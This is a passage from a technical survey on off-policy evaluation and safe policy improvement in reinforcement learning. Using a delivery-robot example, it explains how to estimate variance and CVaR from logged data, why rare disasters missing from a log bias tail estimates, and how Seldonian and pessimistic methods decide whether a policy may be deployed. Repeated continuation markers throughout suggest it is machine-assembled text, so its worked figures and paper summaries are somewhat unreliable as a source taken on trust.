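| Hospital records | 0.746 | 0.69 | 1.19 | 0.008 (missed) | 7.6 × 10²¹ | 1.19 |

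Simply adding synthetic episodes to the real ones produced very narrow intervals that missed the true mean on every task. The doubly robust method is unbiased with any model, but a bad model can make its intervals far too wide to be useful. This happened on two tasks, where the network had failed to learn to predict returns.

DR-PPI's intervals contained the true mean in 96% to 98% of repeated trials. They were clearly narrower than those from importance sampling only for sepsis, where outcomes were random and the model was good. On the hospital records, DR-PPI's interval was as wide as that of ordinary importance sampling, and its width exceeded the true mean. Mandyam and colleagues also had to limit the largest weights in some settings, and their proofs do not account for the bias this adds. A decade after the 2015 bound, better methods can benefit from a good model, but they still need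 relevant data.

### What a bound on the mean leaves out

*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* suggests that a narrow interval centred above the behaviour policy's value is a sign that the new policy is safe to deploy. That is reasonable if "safe" means that average performance is unlikely to drop. This is probably enough for the advertising company, because a bad episode is a visitor who doesn't click, and the company serves millions of visitors.

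This reading goes wrong for the delivery robot. Suppose the owner keeps adding trips to the log, 10% of which use the staircase. Under the usual normal approximation, the 95% lower bound on the mean of "fast" will typically reach 7.5, the mean of "slow", after about 2,000 logged trips, which include about four falls. After 10,000 trips and about twenty falls, the bound is around 8.0. More data makes the owner more certain that "fast" has the higher mean, but the robot will still fall on one in fifty trips under "fast".

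The 2015 bound also discards the information that would reveal the problem. Once returns are scaled so that the worst is 0, a staircase trip that ends in a fall has an importance-weighted return of 0 whatever its weight, and a corridor trip has one of 0 because its weight is 0. The bound therefore can't distinguish a disaster under the target policy from an irrelevant episode. An owner who wants the variance or CVaR of "fast" has to keep the weights and returns separate and use them to estimate the whole return distribution.

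## Estimating variance and tail risk from old data

Importance weights correct the average of the logged returns, but taking the variance or CVaR of the weighted returns gives the wrong value, because neither is a simple average of all returns. An estimator can instead weight the squared returns, or the counts of returns at or below each level.

### Right mean, wrong variance

Suppose the delivery robot again took the staircase on 10% of its logged trips, and its owner wants the variance of "fast", which always takes the staircase. With weights of 10 and 0, as before, the weighted return is 100 for a clean staircase trip, 60 for a delayed one, −500 for a fall and 0 for every corridor trip. These values average 8.48, the correct mean, but their variance is

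$$10\times 142.88-8.48^2\approx 1{,}357,$$

where 142.88 is the average squared return of "fast". The true variance is 142.88 − 8.48², or about 71.

The extra factor of 10 appears because squaring a weighted return also squares its weight, and more data does not remove it. If every staircase trip returned exactly 10, the true variance would be zero, but the weighted returns would still jump between 0 and 100 and have a variance of 900. (The figure of 1,357 does have a use, because it determines the standard error of the estimated mean.)

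An obvious repair is to subtract the estimated mean from each return and square the difference before applying the weight. *High-Confidence Off-Policy (or Counterfactual) Variance Estimation* (Chandak, Shankar and Thomas, 2021) shows that this also falls short, because the estimate is biased for any finite log, although it converges to 71 as the log grows. For the robot, it averages about 200 over logs of ten trips and 72 over logs of a hundred. The bias arises because each trip also contributes to the estimated mean, so its weight gets multiplied by itself. This introduces squares and cubes of the weights, which average 10 and 100 here, whereas the weights themselves average 1.

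The product of weights from two different trips does average 1, because the trips are independent. Chandak and colleagues therefore split the log into two halves, $D_1$ and $D_2$, and estimate the mean once from each:

$$\hat\sigma^2=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_iZ_i^2-\Bigl(\frac{1}{|D_1|}\sum_{i\in D_1}w_iZ_i\Bigr)\Bigl(\frac{1}{|D_2|}\sum_{i\in D_2}w_iZ_i\Bigr).$$

For the robot, the first term averages 142.88 and the product averages 8.48², so the estimate is correct on average. The same problem arises in the gradient of a variance penalty, and using two independent episodes solves it there too.

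The estimate is still noisy. With 1,000 logged trips, its standard error is about 48, compared with 15 for 1,000 live trips of "fast". It can also be negative, which a variance cannot be. A log of just two clean staircase trips would give 1,000 − 100 × 100 = −9,000. Replacing negative estimates with zero avoids impossible values but reintroduces some bias. In long episodes, dropping the importance ratios that come after both rewards in each product lowers the noise without adding bias.

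A confidence interval for the variance needs an upper bound as well as a lower one, and capping large values gives only a lower bound on a mean. The researchers get around this by reversing the tail. Because the weights average 1,

$$E_b[wX]=E_b[w(X-\xi)]+\xi$$

for any constant ξ. If ξ is the largest value $X$ can take, $w(X-\xi)$ is never positive and its long tail points downwards. Cutting off that tail can only raise the average, so a bound computed from the trimmed values is a valid upper bound.

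The method was tested on an insulin-pump simulator, a simulated recommender system and a small maze. The guaranteed intervals were valid but wide. Bootstrap intervals were much tighter but could miss the true variance more often than the stated 5%.

### Counting instead of averaging

An owner who is worried about falls needs more than the variance. Chandak, Niekum and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation*, estimate the whole CDF and then calculate any criterion from it. Their estimator, UnO, adds up weighted counts:

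$$\hat F(x)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,\mathbf 1\{Z_i\le x\}.$$

This works because $F(x)$ is the average of a variable that is 1 when the return is at most $x$ and 0 otherwise. The weight changes how much a trip counts but not its return, so a fall stays at −50 instead of becoming −500.

A typical log of 1,000 trips contains 900 corridor trips, 90 clean staircase trips, 8 delays and 2 falls. Each staircase trip adds 10/1,000, or 0.01, to the CDF. The estimated CDF is therefore 0.02 at −50, 0.10 at 6 and 1.00 at 10, which matches the true CDF of "fast". The owner can use it to calculate the mean (8.48), the variance (71), the 5% VaR (6) and the 5% CVaR (−16.4).

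In real logs, the estimated CDF rarely ends at exactly 1. With 110 staircase trips, it would rise to 1.10, which is impossible for a probability. The owner can cap it at 1 or divide by the total weight, but either adds a little bias. Because the CDF rises in steps, the paper's simplest CVaR formula, which is meant for continuous returns, incorrectly gives −10.4 for "fast". A version in an appendix, based on the Rockafellar-Uryasev formula, gives the correct −16.4.

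UnO can also handle some hidden information, as long as the data have coverage and the log contains the probability of each action at the moment the robot took it. Suppose a dispatching program used the staircase with probability 0.2 on dry days and 0.01 on wet ones, and the log records those probabilities but not the weather. Weighting the staircase trips by the inverses of those probabilities, 5 and 100, restores wet days to their proper share.

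### A band around the CDF

To measure the uncertainty, Chandak and colleagues choose several returns $\kappa_1,\dots,\kappa_K$, which they call key points. At each one, $F(\kappa_i)$ is the mean of a weighted count, so the existing bounds on a mean apply. Write $l_i$ and $u_i$ for the lower and upper bounds. A CDF never decreases, so the bounds also limit it between the key points:

$$F_-(x)=\max_{\kappa_i\le x} l_i,\qquad F_+(x)=\min_{\kappa_i\ge x}u_i .$$

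Beyond the last key point on either side, the band uses the lowest and highest possible returns. If the chances of error at the key points add up to at most 5%, the band contains the whole true CDF with at least 95% probability.

The lower bound on a criterion is its lowest value over all CDFs in the band. For the mean, VaR and CVaR, the worst CDF is $F_+$, which puts as much probability as possible on low returns. For example, suppose the band for "fast" runs from 0.01 to 0.03 at a return of 0, and from 0.07 to 0.13 at a return of 8. The worst CDF has 3% of trips at −50, 10% at 0 and 87% at 8. The best has 1% at 0, 6% at 8 and 93% at 10.

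| Criterion | Lowest value in the band | True value | Highest value in the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5.46 | 8.48 | 9.78 |
| 5% VaR | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| 5% CVaR | −30 | −16.4 | 6.4 |
| Variance | 0.6 | 71 | 110 |

The extreme variances come from other CDFs in the band. The one with the largest variance puts 3% of the probability at −50, 10% at 0 and 87% at 10. Even this band, which leaves CVaR uncertain by 36 points, would take about 10,000 logged trips under the usual normal approximation.

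All these intervals contain their true values whenever the band contains the true CDF. An owner can therefore calculate intervals for twenty criteria from one 95% band, and the chance that any of them misses is still at most 5%. With four separate 95% intervals, the chance that at least one misses could be as high as 20%. The owner may also choose the criterion after seeing the results. The guarantee does not cover choosing the policy this way, because each band describes a single target policy.

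Using more key points leaves smaller gaps between them, but each interval has to be wider to keep the total chance of error at 5%. The researchers use 5% of the data to place the points where the band should enclose the least area, and build the band from the rest of the data. An owner who cares only about CVaR can concentrate the points in the lower tail.

### How much data the bands need

Chandak and colleagues tested UnO on a diabetes simulator, a recommender system and a maze the agent could only partly observe. For the mean, its guaranteed bounds were competitive with those of the 2015 method designed for the mean alone. For the variance, UnO often needed a tenth as much data as the earlier variance method. UnO's weighted counts never multiply one weight by another, but the earlier method squares an estimate of the mean, and with it the weights, so its uncertainty grows extremely fast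 with episode length.

Bounds on CVaR and variance shrank more slowly than bounds on the median. Both depend on the tails, where even a narrow confidence band allows some probability of the lowest possible return. Bootstrap intervals were much tighter, but they are only approximate and have to be calculated separately for each criterion.

### When the environment changes

The staircase may change after the log is collected, for example if it gets a new carpet. If the owner is confident that the new CDF differs from the old one by at most ε at every return, they can account for the change by widening the band by ε on both sides. With ε = 0.01, a 2% chance of a fall could become 3%, which would lower the 5% CVaR of "fast" from −16.4 to −27.6. The method cannot estimate ε after an abrupt change, so the owner has to rely on knowledge of the building.

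Gradual change is easier to handle because the log contains evidence of it. UnO treats each episode's weighted count at a key point as a noisy measurement of the CDF at the time of that episode. It fits a smooth curve through these measurements and extends it to forecast the CDF for a future episode. To estimate how much the forecast varies, it uses the wild bootstrap, which randomly perturbs the deviations from the curve and refits the curve many times.

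The researchers tested this on a recommender system in which users' interests could drift over 1,000 logged episodes, and predicted the next episode's return distribution. When interests did not change, the ordinary band was tighter than the forecasting band and still approximately valid. When interests changed quickly, the ordinary band failed to contain the future CDF. The forecasting band was more accurate but grew wider as the drift sped up. Its guarantee is only approximate and depends on the trend continuing in the same form, so the forecast would miss an abrupt change.

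### How a small error in the CDF becomes a large error in CVaR

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Contextual Bandits*, give a general rule for how much accuracy a criterion needs. They call a criterion ρ Lipschitz if there is a constant $L$ such that

$$|\rho(F_1)-\rho(F_2)|\le L\,\max_x|F_1(x)-F_2(x)|$$

for any two CDFs. An error of ε in the CDF can then change the criterion by at most $L\varepsilon$. If returns span a range of $D$, the constant is $D$ for the mean, $3D^2$ for the variance and $D/\alpha$ for CVaR.

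The robot's returns run from −50 to 10, so $D=60$. With α = 0.05, a CDF error of 0.01 can produce an error of up to 0.6 points in the mean and up to 60/0.05 × 0.01 = 12 points in CVaR. Two policies whose CDFs differ by at most 0.01 can reach this 12-point limit. A policy that always returns 10 has a CVaR of 10, and one that returns −50 on 1% of trips and 10 on the rest has a CVaR of −2.

VaR has no such constant. If falls rose from 4.9% to 5.1% of "fast" trips, the 5% VaR would drop from 6 to −50, while CVaR would change by only about 1 point. A band still gives a valid interval for VaR, but there is no general guarantee of how fast that interval will shrink.

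Huang and colleagues also bound the CDF error itself, for problems like the robot's in which each episode consists of a single decision. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error of the weighted-count CDF, cut off at 1, is at most

$$\frac{4w_{\max}\ln(4/\delta)}{n}+2\sqrt{\frac{2E_b[w^2]\ln(4/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $w_{\max}$ is the largest possible weight. For the robot both $w_{\max}$ and $E_b[w^2]$ are 10. With 95% confidence, the formula gives 0.77 for 1,000 logged trips, and it takes about 3.5 million trips to bring it down to 0.01. The formula is conservative because it has to cover the worst case at every return at once.

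Some of the difficulty is unavoidable, however. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Markov Decision Processes*, proved that, given a large enough log, every estimator of CVaR has an expected error of at least

$$c\,\frac{D}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{E_b[w^2]}{n}}$$

in the least favourable problem, where $c$ is a fixed constant. (Their formulas contain 1 − α where α appears here.) Halving α therefore requires four times as much data for the same guarantee. Weighted counts achieve this rate apart from the constant, so a cleverer estimator can do much better only by using something more than the returns and weights, such as a model of the environment.

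### Adding a model

The 2022 paper extends the doubly robust idea from the mean to the CDF. It starts from a Bellman equation for CDFs. If the whole return is to be at most $x$ and the first reward is $R$, the return from the next state must be at most $(x-R)/\gamma$. Let $\bar F_s$ and $\bar F_{s,a}$ be a model's predicted CDFs for a state and for an action in that state, and $\rho_t$ the importance ratio at step $t$. Working backwards through a logged episode, the estimate is

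$$\hat F_t(x)=\bar F_{S_t}(x)+\rho_t\Bigl[\hat F_{t+1}\Bigl(\frac{x-R_t}{\gamma}\Bigr)-\bar F_{S_t,A_t}(x)\Bigr].$$

After the last step, $\hat F$ is 1 if its argument is zero or more, and 0 otherwise. The estimator averages the results over all logged episodes. As with the mean, the model's errors cancel on average. The subtraction can make the estimated CDF decrease in places or fall below zero, so the method replaces each value with the highest value up to that point and then clips the result to between 0 and 1.

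As with the mean, even a perfect model leaves the noise from random outcomes. Huang and colleagues proved that no unbiased estimator can have less noise than this in a certain class of problems, and that their method reaches this limit when the model is perfect. With 1,000 logged robot trips, a perfect model reduces the standard error of the estimated chance of a fall only from 0.0141 to 0.0140. Episodes with many decisions have much more noise that a model can remove.

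Another improvement costs nothing. The owner can estimate $F(x)$ by counting returns at or below $x$, or estimate $1-F(x)$ by counting returns above it and subtract the result from 1. The two answers differ because the weights in a finite log do not average exactly 1. Suppose a log of 1,000 trips happens to contain 110 staircase trips, including 2 falls. Counting the falls gives a probability of 0.02. Counting the other 108 gives 1.08, and so a probability of −0.08 for a fall. In general, it is better to count the rarer side. Huang and colleagues also propose choosing whichever estimate has the lower sample variance at each return. (One sentence in their paper recommends estimating 1 − F for the lower tail of rewards, but their own variance formulas favour F there.)

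They tested the estimators on two simulated tasks with up to 200 steps per episode. In Cliffwalk, an agent crosses a grid beside a cliff, loses 1 point per step and 100 for stepping off, and sometimes slips towards the edge. In the glucose task, a controller chooses insulin doses for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. It gains 1 point for each step that blood glucose is in the healthy range and loses 1 when it is too high or 2 when it is too low. In both tasks the logs came from a policy that mixed the target policy with random actions.

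The doubly robust estimators had lower errors than all the weighted-count methods, both for the CDF and for the criteria calculated from it. With very little data, the model alone could do better than any of them, because its estimates are stable even if they are biased. But in Cliffwalk, the model predicted low-cost episodes well and high-cost ones poorly, so it was least reliable for the outcomes that matter most to a risk-averse owner. These rare, high-cost outcomes are at the upper end of the distribution, and estimating 1 − F worked far better for CVaR there than estimating F.

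The paper reports results for "CVaR 0.25". Its formulas would make this the average over the worst 75% of outcomes, but its description of the experiments suggests the worst 25%. Either level is much less demanding than the 5% CVaR of a rare fall.

### Estimators without trajectory weights

Many newer methods learn the return distribution from single logged steps, using the distributional Bellman equation with the target policy's actions, which avoids multiplying weights over an episode. Wu, Uehara and Sun (2023), in *Distributional Offline Policy Evaluation with Predictive Error Guarantees*, fit a series of generative models, including diffusion models, which can also handle several kinds of reward at once. *Distributional Off-policy Evaluation with Bellman Residual Minimization* (2024) covers tasks with no fixed end. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Principled Path to Fitted Distributional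 Evaluation*, give general principles for designing such methods and test several on control problems and Atari games.

In *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression*, Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a network that takes a quantile level as an input, so it can estimate any quantile instead of a fixed list. Each training sample combines a logged reward with a random draw from the network's estimate for the target policy's next action. They prove that the method can estimate the whole distribution with the same sample size that conventional methods need for the mean alone.

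Even with that result, the tail can be harder to estimate than the mean. The result measures error by the Wasserstein distance (the probability moved times how far it moves). If an estimator counted every fall of "fast" as a delay, its Wasserstein error would be 0.02 × 56 = 1.12 points, but its estimate of the 5% CVaR would be off by 22.4 points. In general, the CVaR error can be 1/α times the Wasserstein error.

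Other work focuses on measuring the uncertainty. Zenati, Bozkurt and Gretton (2025), in *Doubly-Robust Estimation of Counterfactual Policy Mean Embeddings*, represent the whole outcome distribution as a single point in a space of functions, which gives a convenient statistical test on outcome distributions. *Statistical Efficiency and Inference of Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives error bounds and approximate confidence intervals for methods that store a fixed number of quantiles.

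Conformal methods predict a range for the return of a single future episode. *Conformal Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) tested the idea on an inventory problem, and *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (2025) extended it to tasks with no fixed end. Such a range is useful for planning, but a valid range can still leave out disastrous returns. For example, the range from 6 to 10 contains 98% of the returns of "fast" but excludes all the returns from its falls.

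### When the disaster is missing from the log

In the robot's log, a trip ends in a fall with probability 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002. A log of 1,000 trips therefore has a 0.998^1000 ≈ 13.5% chance of containing no falls. The table shows how the number of falls affects the estimated CVaR, assuming the usual eight or so delays.

| Falls in the log | Probability | Estimated chance of a fall | Estimated 5% CVaR |
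|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.5% | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 27.1% | 0.01 | −5.2 |
| 2 | 27.1% | 0.02 | −16.4 |
| 3 | 18.1% | 0.03 | −27.6 |
| 4 | 9.0% | 0.04 | −38.8 |
| 5 or more | 5.2% | 0.05 or more | −50 |

The estimate is correct in about a quarter of logs and too favourable in about 41%. When a log doesn't contain the fall, the estimated mean and variance are also wrong, at about 9.7 instead of 8.48 and about 1 instead of 71. The usual warning signs don't appear, because the log contains plenty of staircase trips, so the average weight is still close to 1 and the effective sample size is still about 100.

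Resampling the log cannot add the missing fall, so bootstrap intervals for CVaR would be misleadingly narrow and close to 6. A doubly robust estimate would be no better if its model were fitted to the same log.

A valid band would allow for the possibility of falls. With no falls in 1,000 trips, the exact 95% upper limit on the chance that a logged trip ends in a fall is about 0.3%, which corresponds to 3% under "fast". If the next-worst trips return 6, the lower bound on the 5% CVaR is then about −27.5. The log therefore supports only the conclusion that the 5% CVaR is between about −27.5 and 6. This range includes the true value of −16.4, but also values better than the lowest return of many harmless policies.

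This calculation is possible only because every staircase trip has the same weight. General-purpose bounds are looser:

| Bound | Highest chance of a fall not ruled out | Lower bound on 5% CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, for equal weights | 3.0% | −27.5 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 8.6% | −50 |
| Formula of Huang and colleagues (2021) | 77% | −50 |

A lower bound of −50 means only that the worst 5% of trips might all be falls, which the owner could have known without any data. Under the 2021 formula, ruling that out would take about 147,000 logged trips without a fall.

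*Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (Wan, Li and Wu, 2026) uses a deliberately cautious estimator. If the behaviour policy could never have taken the target policy's action in some situation, the estimator sets the CDF for that situation to 1 at every return, as if the outcome were the worst possible. Suppose the robot never used the staircase on wet days, and one day in ten is wet. The estimated chance of the worst return under "fast" is then at least 10%, so its 5% CVaR is −50. But this correction applies only to actions that the behaviour policy never takes. It would not change the estimate from the log with a missing fall, because the robot did use the staircase and the fall is missing only by chance. The paper's error bounds also hold for a whole class of policies at once, so the owner can search for a good policy without invalidating them.

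Extreme value theory extrapolates from moderately bad outcomes to worse ones. In *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients*, Davar, Godin and Garrido (2024) use it to train policies, for example to hedge a financial option. They fit a standard curve to the losses beyond a threshold and use it to estimate the far tail. In their experiments, this worked better than relying on the observed losses alone. Extrapolating this way makes sense when a huge loss is a larger version of an ordinary one. It would not work for the robot, because its delays all return 6 and no curve fitted to them would predict a fall, which returns −50.

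The bands also depend on the lowest possible return, which the owner has to supply. If the owner of the log without falls used its lowest return, 6, as the limit, the lower bound on CVaR would be 6 and the band would be wrong. The value of −50 has to come from another source, such as an engineer's analysis or an accident to another robot. Logs include only harms that have already happened. If a fall could also injure a passer-by, and the owner valued that outcome at −5,000, the same 1,000 trips would give a lower bound of about −2,990 instead of −27.5.

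## Deciding whether a new policy may be run

Before using an estimate to decide whether to run a new policy, somebody must choose how good the policy has to be and how often the test may be wrong. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) turned their lower bound on the mean return into a decision rule based on these two choices. Someone worried about rare disasters can replace the mean with CVaR or variance, but the test then needs much more data.

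### One candidate and one test

The user sets a floor for the mean return and an allowed error rate. For the delivery robot, the owner might choose a floor of 7.5, the mean of "slow", and an error rate of 5%. The program then takes three steps:

1. It sets aside one fifth of the logged episodes for a search and keeps the rest for a test.
2. It searches the first part for a single candidate. Among the policies that it expects to pass the test, it picks the one with the highest estimated mean.
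3. It computes the candidate's 95% lower bound from the test episodes. If the bound reaches the floor, the program returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found" and the old policy stays in place.

The program returns a policy below the floor at most 5% of the time, but a policy that passes can be much less than 95% likely to be good. For example, if only one candidate in a hundred is above the floor, and the test passes every good candidate and 5% of the bad ones, about five in six of the policies that pass are bad.

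The guarantee depends on testing only one candidate. If the program tested two policies on the same episodes and returned whichever passed, its error rate could reach 10%. With twenty bad policies and independent errors, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. An owner who adjusts a candidate after it fails and tests it again on the same data can raise the error rate in the same way.

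Another solution is to divide the allowed error among the candidates, for example by testing each of twenty policies at 0.25%. Under the usual normal approximation, equally narrow margins then require about 2.9 times as much data. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses this correction for one-step decisions, such as whether to treat a patient. Its candidate policies keep the old policy's choice wherever promising alternatives disagree. In tests on synthetic data, the error rate stayed at or below 5%. The method found improvements more often than two versions of the 2015 method when there were 1,000 or more observations, but testing a single candidate worked better with 500 or fewer.

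*CSPI-MT* (2024) argues that existing safety tests too often keep the old policy because they lack statistical power, and it also tests several candidate policies. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) applies a similar rule to language models that generate N answers and return the one with the highest reward score. It computes lower bounds on the improvement for all candidate values of N together, and returns to generating a single answer if none of the bounds is positive. The bounds are guaranteed to hold only in the limit of large samples.

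### Three bounds compared

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* compares three lower bounds. The first is the earlier concentration inequality with capped values, which is valid for any number of episodes. The second uses Student's t-test, which assumes that the sample mean is normally distributed. The third uses a bootstrap with corrections for bias and skew.

On skewed samples, the bound from the concentration inequality again never exceeded the true mean, while the bootstrap's bound did about 5% of the time. The t-test's bound exceeded it less than 5% of the time in small samples and close to 5% of the time in large ones.

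The researchers then used the bounds to improve policies in a small gridworld, in mountain car and in a marketing task based on a Fortune 20 company's data. In mountain car, the concentration inequality never allowed a change with 50 logged episodes, but it did with 900. Keeping candidates closer to the old policy reduced that number to 400. The bootstrap needed the least data, and could allow improvements after as few as 50 episodes when the program updated the policy repeatedly. With 5,000 episodes, all three methods led to an optimal policy.

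The program made no errors in the gridworld or the marketing task, and its error rate in mountain car was below 0.6%. The marketing result is weak evidence because it comes from ten runs. If the true error rate were 5%, ten runs would still contain no errors about 60% of the time. All the guarantees also depend on the environment staying the same after the log ends.

### Testing the tail instead of the mean

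"Fast" passes the mean test once the log is long enough, because its mean really is above 7.5. To reject it for its falls, the owner has to change the requirement to

$$\underline{\mathrm{CVaR}}_{\alpha}(\pi)\ge b\qquad\text{or}\qquad \overline{\mathrm{Var}}(\pi)\le v,$$

where the lines mark a 95% lower bound on CVaR and a 95% upper bound on variance. A confidence band around the CDF can supply both, so the owner can require a good mean and a good CVaR without dividing the allowed error between them.

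The "ramp" policy returns −50 if the robot falls and 10 otherwise. If the ramp is actually harmless, every logged ramp trip ends without a fall. The table gives the number of such trips needed to establish each requirement with 95% confidence.

| Requirement | Highest acceptable chance of a fall | Clean ramp trips needed |
|---|---|---|
| Mean at least 7.5 | 4.2% | 71 |
| Variance at most 10 | 0.28% | 1,074 |
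| 5% CVaR at least 7 | 0.25% | 1,197 |

If the robot took the ramp on a tenth of its logged trips, the CVaR test would need about 12,000 logged trips, compared with about 710 for the mean. The ratio could be higher, since CVaR can need 1/α² times as much data as the mean for the same error in points, which is 400 times as much at α = 0.05.

A strict test also rejects many good policies. If the robot fell on one ramp trip in a thousand, the 5% CVaR would be 8.8, well above the required 7. But about 70% of logs with 1,197 ramp trips would contain at least one fall, which is enough to fail the test. The variance test would also reject the policy "lucky", however much data the owner collected, because its unexpectedly high returns raise the variance.

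The choice of bound matters more for the tail than for the mean. A small sample usually underestimates an importance-weighted mean, so the error is on the safe side, but it tends to overestimate CVaR because it often misses rare disasters. The ramp would pass a bootstrap test after ten trips without a fall, but that would happen about two thirds of the time even if the chance of a fall were 4% per trip.

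A policy trained with a CVaR limit in its objective still needs to be tested. *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk* (2023) trains policies on data from other policies while limiting the CVaR of costs. It approximates CVaR from the mean and standard deviation with a formula that is exact for a normal distribution. For "fast", this formula gives a 5% CVaR of about −8.9, while the true value is −16.4. A policy could therefore meet the approximate limit and still have an unacceptable tail.

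### Seldonian algorithms

Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, generalised the rule so that users can define the harm they want to limit. They call an algorithm Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, if it satisfies

$$\Pr\bigl(g(a(D))\le 0\bigr)\ge 1-\delta .$$

Here $D$ is the data, $a(D)$ is the policy the algorithm returns, and $g$ is positive when a policy is unacceptable. The algorithm's designer has to guarantee the probability, so the user only needs to choose $g$ and δ. The definition would allow a limit on CVaR, but the paper's reinforcement learning algorithm limits the increase in average harm relative to the old policy. If harm is 1 for a fall and 0 otherwise, the algorithm limits the increase in the chance of a fall.

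The test case was insulin dosing for type 1 diabetes, and the harm was the prevalence of dangerously low blood sugar. Across 200 trials in a detailed metabolic simulator, the Seldonian algorithm never returned a policy that increased this harm. A standard algorithm often did, even though its reward function penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm found better policies with three to six months of data.

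The robot's owner would have to allow some increase in harm, because "slow" never falls and no finite log can prove that another policy never will. Allowing the frequency of falls to rise by 0.25 percentage points would be equivalent to the CVaR requirement for "ramp" in the table, because every fall there is equally severe. If falls varied in severity, a limit on their frequency would count a fall that scratches the robot the same as one that wrecks it.

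### Pessimistic policy learning

Wan and colleagues combine the search and the risk estimate. For each policy π, their method estimates a risk score $\hat\rho_\pi$ from the logged data and subtracts a penalty for uncertainty:

$$\tilde\pi=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\bigl\{\hat\rho_\pi-L\,R(\pi)\bigr\}.$$

$R(\pi)$ bounds the error in the policy's estimated CDF, and the Lipschitz constant $L$ converts that error into an error in the risk score. Because the bounds hold for a whole class of policies at once, the chosen policy's score is, with high probability, within $2L\,R(\pi^*)$ of the score of the best policy, $\pi^*$. Only the best policy needs good coverage, because the penalty makes the program less likely to choose a poorly covered policy by mistake.

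The possible loss shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, as it does for the mean. Wan and colleagues conclude that optimising these risk criteria is statistically no harder than optimising the mean. This is true of the rate, but the constant $L$ is 1/α times larger for CVaR than for the mean.

The robot's choice between "fast" and "slow" shows how large the penalty can be. With 10,000 logged trips, a tenth of them on the staircase, one of the paper's formulas gives a CVaR penalty of about 430 points for "slow" and 1,660 for "fast". Returns span only 60 points. The rule would choose "slow", but mainly because the log contains more corridor trips. Reducing the penalty for "slow" to 5 points would require more than 100 million logged trips.

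The paper is purely theoretical. It covers only one-step decisions and leaves decisions over many steps to future work. Its main guarantee compares the chosen policy with the best available one, which may itself be too dangerous to run. To test safety, the owner would still have to compare the lower bound with a minimum acceptable value.

### Bad policies on a shortlist

Companies often use off-policy estimates to pick several policies for a live trial. An estimator with a small average error can still put a terrible policy on that list. Suppose it scores nineteen of twenty policies perfectly but estimates the last one's mean as 10 when the true mean is −20. The average error is only 1.5 points, but the worst policy may rank first.

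Kiyohara, Kishimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation*, proposed a measure of this danger. It takes the $k$ policies that an estimator ranks highest, $\Pi_k$, and uses their true means $J(\pi)$:

$$\text{SharpeRatio@}k=\frac{\max_{\pi\in\Pi_k}J(\pi)-J(\pi_b)}{\mathrm{std}_{\pi\in\Pi_k}\,J(\pi)},$$

where $\pi_b$ is the behaviour policy. The numerator is the improvement that the trial could find, and the denominator is the spread in quality among the policies on trial. With a behaviour policy whose mean is 7.5, three possible shortlists score as follows:

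| True means of the three policies | Improvement | Standard deviation | SharpeRatio@3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5, 8.4, 8.3 | 1.0 | 0.08 | 12.2 |
| 8.5, 8.4, −20 | 1.0 | 13.4 | 0.07 |
| 20, 8.4, 8.3 | 12.5 | 5.5 | 2.3 |

The measure correctly gives the second shortlist a very low score. But it also ranks the third below the first, although the third is at least as good in every position. Like the ordinary Sharpe ratio, it penalises variation even when that variation comes from unusually good results.

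Kiyohara and colleagues compared estimators on seven simulated control tasks, with ten trials on each. The best estimator according to SharpeRatio@5 differed from the best according to rank correlation in 36 of the 70 trials, mean squared error in 42, and regret in 59. Regret is how far the estimator's top-ranked policy falls short of the best one. The usual accuracy measures are therefore a poor guide to which estimator will produce a safe shortlist.

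The measure also has limits. In one of the paper's examples, where the behaviour policy was already very good, an estimator that ranked policies at random scored higher than a cautious one because random choices were more likely to include a better policy. The measure also uses each policy's mean, so "fast" would count as a good policy to try. Because it requires the true means, researchers can calculate it in a simulator, but an owner cannot calculate it before a trial.

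### Moving in small steps

A policy close to the old one is easier to evaluate. Suppose the robot took the staircase on 1% of 1,000 logged trips. For "fast", which always takes it, the effective sample size is 10. For a policy that takes it on 5% of trips, the effective sample size is about 860. If that policy passes the test and runs for another 1,000 trips, the new log will contain about 50 staircase trips instead of 10. The owner can then use the new log to evaluate a policy that takes the staircase more often.

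The small step also limits the harm. The 5% policy would fall about once in a thousand trips, and its 5% CVaR is 5.78, compared with 7 for "slow". If the owner required a CVaR of at least 5, the staircase share could rise only to about 8%, so the process would stop well short of "fast".

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* includes a staged version of its algorithm, which runs an approved policy, adds the new episodes to the log and searches again for a better policy. In mountain car, with the t-test or bootstrap, 200 episodes collected in stages produced policies with a mean return between 0.7 and 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1. Policies found from 200 episodes of the original policy had a mean return of about 0.6. The recommended version reuses old test episodes, even though they have influenced which policies ran later. The researchers expect the resulting error to be small, but the formal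 guarantee covers only the first change of policy.

Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke (2020), in *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits*, use a stricter comparison, replacing the running policy only when the new policy's lower bound is at least as high as the running policy's upper bound. In their text-classification and document-retrieval experiments, the method did not perform worse than the original policy. However, it tests each policy on the same data that trained it, and the guarantee applies to each check separately rather than to the whole sequence.

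Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB) limits the size of each step according to the data. As *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) explains, it departs from the old policy only where the log contains enough observations. For a new policy $\pi_I$ and an old one $\pi_B$, the aim is

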